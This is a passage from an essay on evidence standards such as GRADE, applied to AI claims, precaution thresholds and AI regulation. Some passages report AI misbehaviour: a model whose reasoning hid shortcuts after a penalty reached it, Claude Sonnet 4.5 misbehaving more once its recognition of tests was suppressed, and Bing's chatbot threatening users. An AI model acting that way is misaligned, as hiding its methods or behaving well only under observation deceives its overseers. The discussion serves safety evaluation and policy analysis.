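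Ratnayake (2026) shows in *Mechanisms Matter* how an assumption about mechanisms can shape a trial. Large droplets from a cough soon fall to the ground, but smaller particles, called aerosols, can fill a room. Two of the five trials that compared surgical masks with closer-fitting respirators assumed that droplets mattered most. Staff in those trials wore their masks or respirators during risky procedures and when near infected patients, within one metre in one trial and 1.83 metres in the other. Neither trial found a significant difference. If aerosols carried the infection, staff in both groups could have caught it when they were wearing neither a mask nor a respirator.

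The trial that Ratnayake regards as a better model had 1,669 hospital workers in Beijing. One group wore respirators for the whole shift.

| Workers affected | Surgical mask, whole shift | Respirator, risky procedures only | Respirator, whole shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory illness, judged by symptoms | 17.1% | 11.8% | 7.2% |
| Bacteria found in laboratory tests | 21.0% | 14.5% | 9.0% |
| Respiratory virus confirmed in laboratory tests | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
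| Influenza confirmed in laboratory tests | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because workers knew what they were wearing, which can affect which symptoms they report. The second row is harder to dismiss, but Ratnayake acknowledges that the trial found no difference for viruses, the focus of the argument during the pandemic. Two of the three trials that allowed for aerosols found a significant difference on some outcome. If two of the five trials had found differences purely by chance, both would have been among those three 30% of the time. The aerosol explanation is plausible and deserves a properly designed trial, but these five trials don't confirm it.

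Medicine has good reason to be wary of plausible explanations. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often precede sudden death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The drugs worked as intended on the heartbeats, but in a large American trial they more than doubled the death rate. Knowledge of mechanisms may be more useful for deciding what not to believe. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* links the poor record of old drugs against the virus to testing too many ideas with weak mechanistic evidence. Alasdair Munro, in *The Pandemic Evidence Failure*, thinks Greenhalgh's side has missed the larger problem, that governments learned so little from the many measures they took during the pandemic. The two complaints are compatible, since better knowledge of aerosols would have helped researchers design better trials, provided someone had been willing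 to run them.

The most useful mechanistic evidence about an AI model often comes from knowing how its developer trained it. In the Google run that Dragan and Popa describe, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Anyone who knew this would have had good reason to doubt that the model was taking fewer shortcuts just because its reasoning mentioned fewer. Interpretability research, which examines the calculations inside a model, can provide more direct evidence. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This supported the suspicion that recognising tests had improved its behaviour.

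AI researchers have an advantage over physiologists because they can copy a model, alter one part and run the same task a thousand times. But they can explain only some of what a large model does, and the model may reach the same behaviour by a route they haven't found. Finding a pattern linked to deception is therefore a good reason to lower confidence in a model's safety, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

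Evidence about how people use AI can be stronger. In the Turkish experiment, students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers avoided the loss in exam scores. That chatbot differed in other ways too, so the test was not perfect, but changing the suspected cause and observing the result is much more convincing than a plausible explanation that students became lazy.

### Effective at what?

The education philosopher Gert Biesta raised a different objection in *Why "What Works" Won't Work* (2007). Research can show how effectively a method achieves a goal, but it can't settle what the goal should be. Biesta also denies that teaching is like medical treatment, because pupils have to interpret what a teacher does before they can learn from it. Pupils also learn from the way a teacher gets a result. Even if physical punishment were the most effective way to stop disruption, most societies would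 still reject it. In later work Biesta distinguishes three purposes of education: giving pupils knowledge and skills, bringing them into a society and its traditions, and helping them become independent people.

Someone defending GRADE could reply that a panel chooses the important outcomes before it looks at any studies, and that it keeps the rating of the evidence separate from the recommendation. The panel could therefore list independence as a critical outcome. In practice, it would probably find no studies that measured independence, and the finished table would mostly cover test scores. Biesta's argument doesn't weaken the claim that an AI tutor raises algebra marks, but it does weaken the inference that the tutor is therefore good for pupils, particularly if they stop asking each other for help.

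Ilkka Tuomi's criticism of research on AI in schools does not depend on a philosophy of education. The retracted meta-analysis of ChatGPT had the search, inclusion criteria and statistics of a serious review, but Tuomi doubted the quality of the studies in it. Most evidence pyramids put meta-analyses at the top, so the paper's format gave it more authority than its material justified. A GRADE panel would have had grounds to lower the rating because studies were small and poorly controlled, results disagreed, and there were signs of missing studies. Three deductions lower even randomised evidence from high to very low. But the panel might not have noticed that some of the numbers were wrong.

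### GRADE's own record

People who recommend a method for judging evidence ought to have some evidence that it works. The results for GRADE are mixed.

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (2013), Mustafa and colleagues asked 25 students and GRADE working group members to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters' first impressions was only about 0.3 in both groups. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 among the students and 0.72 among the members. The raters had just completed training exercises and were looking at the same summaries, so ordinary reviewers may agree less often.

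Agreement between reviewers is of little value if their grades are wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) tested whether better grades identify estimates that will hold up, and found that the grades predicted this poorly. They took outcomes for which Cochrane had high-quality evidence, prepared 160 sets of documents representing evidence of varying quality, and had professional reviewers grade them using an American version of GRADE. If one estimate stayed stable and another didn't, the chance that the stable one had the better grade was between 56% and 58%, depending on the definition of stable, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

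That is a poor result, but the study may be a little unfair to GRADE. It included only topics that eventually had high-quality evidence. This excluded topics where early results did not hold up and nobody ever ran a good trial, which are the ones where a low rating would have been most useful.

Djulbegovic and colleagues (2022) compared original Cochrane reviews with their updates in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*. In 207 pairs, the odds that the rating changed were 2.1 times as high if it had started at low or very low (95% interval 1.19 to 4.12). But the estimated effects did not shift in a different direction when the rating rose than when it fell. Low certainty therefore didn't mean that a benefit was exaggerated, and a reader can't correct for it by assuming a smaller benefit. The study measures whether later reviewers changed the rating,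 which is not quite the same as whether the earlier reviewers were wrong.

GRADE is strict. Fleming and colleagues (2016) found that 13.5% of 608 Cochrane reviews had high-quality evidence for their main outcome, while 56% had low or very low-quality evidence. Ratings in public health will probably be lower, because many of its policies are hard to test in a trial. For example, American road safety officials estimate that seat belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by 45%. That is a relative risk of 0.55, which just misses the 0.5 threshold at which reviewers consider raising the rating of observational evidence for a large effect. A panel that applied the threshold mechanically would keep the rating at low, although crash tests and basic physics leave little doubt that seat belts work.

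### The defenders' reply

GRADE's defenders have good answers to much of this. GRADE reviewers can rate a trial very low and an observational study high, whereas critics often attack a pyramid with trials at the top. The link between smoking and lung cancer, one of Stegenga's examples of excellent evidence without randomisation, easily passes GRADE's threshold for a very large effect. The thresholds are also guides, so a panel could raise its rating of the evidence on seat belts and publish its reasons.

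Mechanisms also have a role in GRADE, although it is not clearly labeled. Reviewers use them to decide whether evidence from adults applies to children, or whether lower blood pressure is a reasonable proxy for fewer strokes. Murad and Saadi (2022) replied to Greenhalgh's call for change in the same journal. Even Ratnayake, who wants reviewers to use mechanisms much more, notes that Cochrane already advises them in its handbook to consider how complex treatments work.

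The best reply is that people who abandon a structured method still have to make the same choices. Someone has to decide whether a weak trial outweighs a strong laboratory result, and may never explain how they decided if no form requires it. Mustafa's results for first impressions show that even experts agree less when they judge without a structured method. Greenhalgh's team apparently takes this argument seriously, since its response to GRADE is another explicit method rather than unaided judgement.

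This reply shows that structure is useful, but not that GRADE has the right structure or that study design should decide where the rating starts. A panel using the same forms with a different starting rule might agree just as often.

### What parachutes prove

In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. Their mock review, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, suggested that the keenest advocates of evidence-based medicine volunteer for such a trial. People have cited it ever since to argue that some things are too obvious to test.

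Some interventions work so obviously that they don't need a randomized trial. A parachute works within minutes, nearly everyone who falls from a plane without one dies, and anybody can see why it helps. Those conditions rarely occur together. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes et al., 2018) found 35 medical practices that had been compared to a parachute. Researchers had run or started trials of 22 of them, and only six of those had clearly shown a benefit.

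In the same year Yeh and colleagues ran the missing trial as a joke. They randomly gave 23 people either a parachute or an empty backpack and had them jump from an aircraft. Nobody was hurt, because the aircraft was on the ground and the average drop was 0.6 metres. The trial was randomised and had complete data on an objective outcome, but it included only people who were in no danger. A test of an AI model's safeguards has the same fault if it uses only clumsy attacks.

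A few claims about AI, like the claim that parachutes work, can be established without a control group. For example, if a computer checks every step of a proof written by a model, that is enough to show the model can write that proof. Claims that AI improves learning do need a control group, because pupils learn without AI, the gains are modest, and there are plausible reasons to expect harm as well as benefit. A developer who says that a new safeguard obviously works should have to explain what would happen without it and how they know.

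### A less rigid scheme

A scheme for AI claims could keep most of GRADE, including its separate ratings for each outcome, its five reasons for lowering a rating and its published explanations. The starting level would depend on the claim as well as the design. Randomised trials would still start high for claims about effects on people. Comparisons in which two models attempt the same tasks would also start high if someone with no stake in the result chose the baseline and set it up properly. Panels would rate each link in a safety argument separately, so the argument as a whole would have no starting level.

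Evidence about mechanisms would get its own line in the table and could raise or lower a rating by one level. It could raise a rating only if researchers had changed the supposed cause and seen the outcome change, because a plausible explanation alone would not be enough. For now, interpretability findings could lower the rating of a safety claim but rarely raise it.

Next to each average, the table would show how much the effect varied and which support factors the researchers had recorded. Teachers, pupils or other affected people would help choose the outcomes before anyone searched for studies. If no study had measured an outcome, its row would stay, marked "no evidence".

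Researchers should also check the scheme's ratings against later studies. Each time a panel rated an estimate, it would state the probability that the next good study would find an effect within a given range. Suppose panels gave an average probability of 90% for high-certainty estimates and 60% for low-certainty ones, but later results fell within the range 75% of the time for both. The ratings would then have failed to separate more reliable estimates from less reliable ones, however carefully the panels had explained them. Finding this out can take a decade in medicine. New AI models arrive so often that researchers might have a first answer within a year or two for a scheme with a few hundred ratings, if they repeated enough of the studies.

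## How much certainty a decision needs

Suppose a panel finds low-certainty evidence that an AI tutor makes pupils worse at working unaided. One school bans the tutor, another switches to a version that gives hints instead of answers, and a third changes nothing. All three may have understood the panel's rating correctly, because the decision also depends on the drawbacks of each choice and how much harm it would prevent.

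### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that a harm occurs if nobody acts, *L* the loss if it does, and *e* the share of that loss a precaution would prevent. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *pL*. The precaution costs *C* and leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, so it is worth taking when

$$C + p(1-e)L < pL \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

In words, act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided.

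A cheap precaution against a large harm can be justified even if the harm is unlikely. Suppose a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests costs $5 million a year, including the time legitimate biologists lose when it blocks them by mistake. An attack would do $10 billion of damage, and the filter would prevent half of the expected loss. The filter is then worth its cost if the probability of an attack is above 5 million / 5 billion, or 0.1% a year. An estimate that the risk is between 1% and 30% is imprecise, but every value in that range justifies the filter. Anyone who wants to remove it has to show that the risk is below 0.1% a year. By the rule of three, that would take about 3,000 years without an attack, so they would need evidence other than the absence of past attacks.

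Suppose instead that a district with 10,000 pupils is considering banning the tutor. The tutor is worth $300 a year per pupil in better exam results and saved teaching time, while the feared loss of unaided skill would cost $1,000 per pupil. A ban gives up $3 million to avoid a possible loss of $10 million, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of that loss is above 30%. Switching to hints costs $20 per pupil and prevents 80% of the loss, so its threshold is only 2.5%. The table shows the expected gain from each option compared with doing nothing.

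| Chance that the harm is real | Ban | Hints only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$2.9 million | −$0.12 million |
| 10% | −$2.0 million | +$0.6 million |
| 50% | +$2.0 million | +$3.8 million |
| 100% | +$7.0 million | +$7.8 million |

A 50% chance of harm is well above the threshold for the ban, but the ban is still a worse choice than the hints. With these numbers, it is never the better choice, even if the harm is certain. A threshold only compares an action with doing nothing, so a decision-maker should look for precautions with smaller downsides before arguing about the evidence for one with large downsides.

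The formula also counts everyone's losses, including those a company may ignore. If the developer in the first example expects to pay only 1% of the damage from an attack, its own threshold for installing the filter is 10%, a hundred times the public's. The developer and the public could therefore disagree about the filter even if they agreed on all the evidence.

### How GRADE gets from evidence to a decision

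GRADE panels rarely calculate a threshold, but they consider most of the same factors. *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues, 2016) introduced a structured form for this step. The World Health Organization's version has eight criteria: the quality of the evidence (how certain it is), how people value the outcomes, the balance of benefits and harms, resources, the priority of the problem, equity and human rights, acceptability, and feasibility.

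The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* requires panels to record a judgement on each criterion they use, with the evidence behind it. Panels then make a strong or conditional recommendation for or against an option.

Guyatt and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, advise panels to make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, except in special circumstances. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists five such circumstances in a table that Guyatt supplied.

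| Situation | Medical example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Life is in danger and the benefit is uncertain | An antiviral for bird flu, when the evidence came from seasonal flu | For |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established | Two immune-suppressing drugs for a scarring lung disease | Against |
| Two options seem to work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Clearing a stomach infection instead of giving radiotherapy for an early lymphoma | For the safer or cheaper option |
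| Two options definitely work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Newer blood thinners for pregnant women | Against the riskier option |
| The harm could be catastrophic | Testosterone for men who have prostate cancer | Against |

According to MAGICapp, in all five situations the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The biology filter qualifies because a needless filter wastes $5 million, while lacking a needed one could cost a thousand times as much. The fourth situation would cover a choice between two tutors that raise marks equally, when one may weaken students' ability to work unaided. Banning a useful tutor because of low-certainty evidence fits none of the five, so a panel could recommend the ban only conditionally.

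Panels don't always follow these rules. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined eight Irish national guidelines and found 78 strong recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence. None of the guidelines cited any of the five situations. The researchers could match about 55 of the 78 recommendations to one of the situations afterwards, most often the first. Many of the rest were administrative, such as which organisation should take charge of a procedure. Justifications are easy to find afterwards, and "catastrophic" can be interpreted broadly, so an AI panel that relies on one of the five situations should name it and state the consequences of a mistaken precaution.

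### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments face the same choice with higher stakes and worse evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that waiting for strong evidence can prevent anyone from getting it. Companies hold much of the information and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful missions.

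One historical argument is that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay rules. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy argued similarly in 1990. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it can't establish that AI is as dangerous as tobacco. People would also have demanded evidence of harms that turned out to be imaginary.

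The more useful part of the paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and respond to the objections that these would be burdensome and could lead to stricter rules. They argue that large developers have already promised to do the most burdensome ones, and that if the information later leads to stricter rules, that will be because it persuaded people.

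The tutor example shows what such information can be worth. Suppose the hints version doesn't exist, and the district puts the chance of harm at 25%, just below the 30% threshold for a ban. Allowing the tutor has an expected loss of $2.5 million. If a perfect trial could settle the question first, the district would ban the tutor only if the harm was real, at an expected cost of 0.25 × $3 million, or $750,000. The trial would therefore be worth up to $1.75 million. It would be worth less if pupils lost the skill during the trial, and nothing if the district would do the same thing whatever the result.

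Rishi Bommasani and colleagues take the other side of this dispute, though their position is not very different. In a 2024 article they wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues criticised that article as vague and objected that it did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The group's 2025 article in Science, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, is more specific. It argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster, through testing before release, more disclosure by developers, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. Those measures overlap heavily with the list of 15.

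People who doubt the probabilities themselves make a stronger case for demanding firm evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. In a 2024 essay, they add that a free society should not restrict people based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as an expert's unexplained guess of 5%. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

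This objection is serious because the threshold formula's result depends heavily on the probability used. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it justifies spending $100 million to prevent it, and a one-in-a-thousand chance justifies $100 billion. Someone who can't tell those probabilities apart could use the formula to defend anything from a modest filter to a national ban. Restrictions can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that confining powerful models to a few companies concentrates power and makes society less resilient, and a ban prevents people from learning whether the system was safe.

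One reply is that a government relies on some estimate of the risk even if it refuses to make one. If it allows a model that it could have delayed, it has acted as though the risk were below the threshold for delay. This argument works well for cheap measures, because almost any plausible estimate may exceed a threshold of 0.1%. It does much less to justify expensive measures, because plausible estimates fall both above and below their thresholds. It is therefore reasonable to demand firm evidence before banning a model, but that demand is hard to defend when the measure is only a requirement to report incidents.

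The remaining disagreement is mostly about who bears the burden of proof, and for which claims. Hardly anyone objects to making a company support a claim that its AI tutor raises marks. For claims that a model is safe enough to release, Casado's position puts the burden on the regulator, while a licensing system puts it on the developer. If the evidence is thin, the model is therefore released under Casado's position but kept off the market under licensing.

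A practical reason to give developers much of the burden of proof is that they have the model, the logs and the staff to run the tests, so they can produce evidence more easily than anyone else. They will also produce more of it if the burden is on them. But nobody can prove that a system will never cause serious harm, so requiring that proof amounts to a ban. The law therefore has to specify how small a developer must show the risk to be, and what would count as showing it.

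### What regulators require

American advertising law puts the burden of proof for claims of benefit on the seller. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an objective claim in an advertisement as a promise that the company already has a reasonable basis for it. The amount of evidence required depends on factors the commission set out in a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. They include the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts would consider reasonable. These factors are roughly the threshold formula put into words. For health claims, the commission generally expects randomised trials.

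In April 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but according to the commission, independent tests found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than guessing. The underlying model was trained on academic writing, so even a good result on essays would have been only indirect evidence of the tool's accuracy on other kinds of text. Under the settlement, Workado may not make claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. The rule covers only what sellers claim, so it doesn't require any evidence of safety from a company that never mentions safety in its advertising.

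In Britain, the 2022 version of NICE's evidence standards for digital health technologies sorts products into three tiers by purpose, and the evidence a product needs depends on its tier. Tier A covers software that saves money or staff time without directly affecting patients, such as a scheduling system. Tier B covers tools that help people look after their own health, such as a symptom diary. Tier C covers tools that diagnose or treat illness or guide decisions about care. A tier C treatment needs a good controlled study of its effect on patients, preferably a randomised trial, whereas a scheduling system does not. The framework guides health service buyers and is not a law. It is hard to apply to general-purpose AI because one chatbot can belong in all three tiers at once.

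The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses that problem by focusing on the model. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers that sign it must assess four kinds of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define in advance which levels of risk are acceptable, and may proceed only if the model stays within them. They also send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margin they have allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. These conditions are much like the defeaters listed in a safety case.

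California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires disclosure more than proof of safety. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or require official approval for a release.

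California's law is essentially a process rule in Casper and colleagues' sense. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because he wanted an approach grounded in empirical evidence, then signed this one a year later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules but waiting may leave people exposed. The state therefore starts by requiring companies to disclose the evidence behind their practices and giving officials some power to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The Carnegie report also concludes that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Without these, companies may produce many disclosures that nobody can check.

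### Approval before release

Congress is now debating whether developers should have to satisfy an outside party before they release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

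| Proposal | Who tests the model | What decides whether it can be released |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it if it seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
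| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | The government can block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above a set size |

The MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof most clearly on the developer. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability would bring a developer's own threshold closer to the public's, because the developer would pay for more of the damage.

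Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, wants companies to "show they've done their homework" before their AI systems are widely used (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months. Four frontier models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial with novices, so the first models held to the new standards would be several generations beyond today's.

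Anthropic's draft would set the size of harm at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and would count only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The word "imminent" is difficult to interpret. Suppose delaying a release by two months costs $200 million and gives the developer time to fix a flaw that otherwise has a 5% chance of leading to a $10 billion attack. The delay is worth its cost if that chance is above 2%, so it is well justified here. But a court might decide that a 5% chance of an attack at some unknown date is not an imminent risk.

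Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible. In the draft's favour, blocking a model is among the most expensive things a regulator can do, and a vague standard would let officials do it for poor reasons. The SAFE AI Act also reserves emergency powers for serious and immediate danger, but it adds ordinary safety standards that a model must meet before anyone uses it, so a regulator would not have to wait for an emergency to act.

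Companies may have to produce more outside evidence even before Congress votes on legislation. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### If-then commitments

A developer can also decide, before seeing any results, what evidence would make it act. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, we will have safeguards Y in place", which include a promise to delay if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to protect the model against theft and misuse before proceeding. People who disagree about how soon models will have this ability can still agree on what to do if they get it. A threshold set early is also harder to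 move once a finished product is waiting for release.

The threshold has to suit both the test and the safeguard. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Among flagged models, the chance of danger is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 33\%$$

Among models that pass the test, the chance of danger is about 1.4%. If delaying a release is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 20%, a flag is enough reason to delay. If an easy-to-run filter is worthwhile above 1%, the developer should keep it even when the model passes, so the test result affects only the decision about delay.

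Commitments can also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This put the burden of proof on showing that the protections were unnecessary. Such a rule can fail if the test is vague. The lowest answer on Anthropic's later staff survey was "below 50%", so the survey could not have shown whether a model had crossed a threshold of 20%.

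Another weakness of voluntary commitments is that companies can rewrite them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That may be a sensible response to competition, but if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. California's law makes rewriting harder by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. The state can also fine them up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own rules, though a developer that would lose $200 million by delaying a release might choose to pay the fine.
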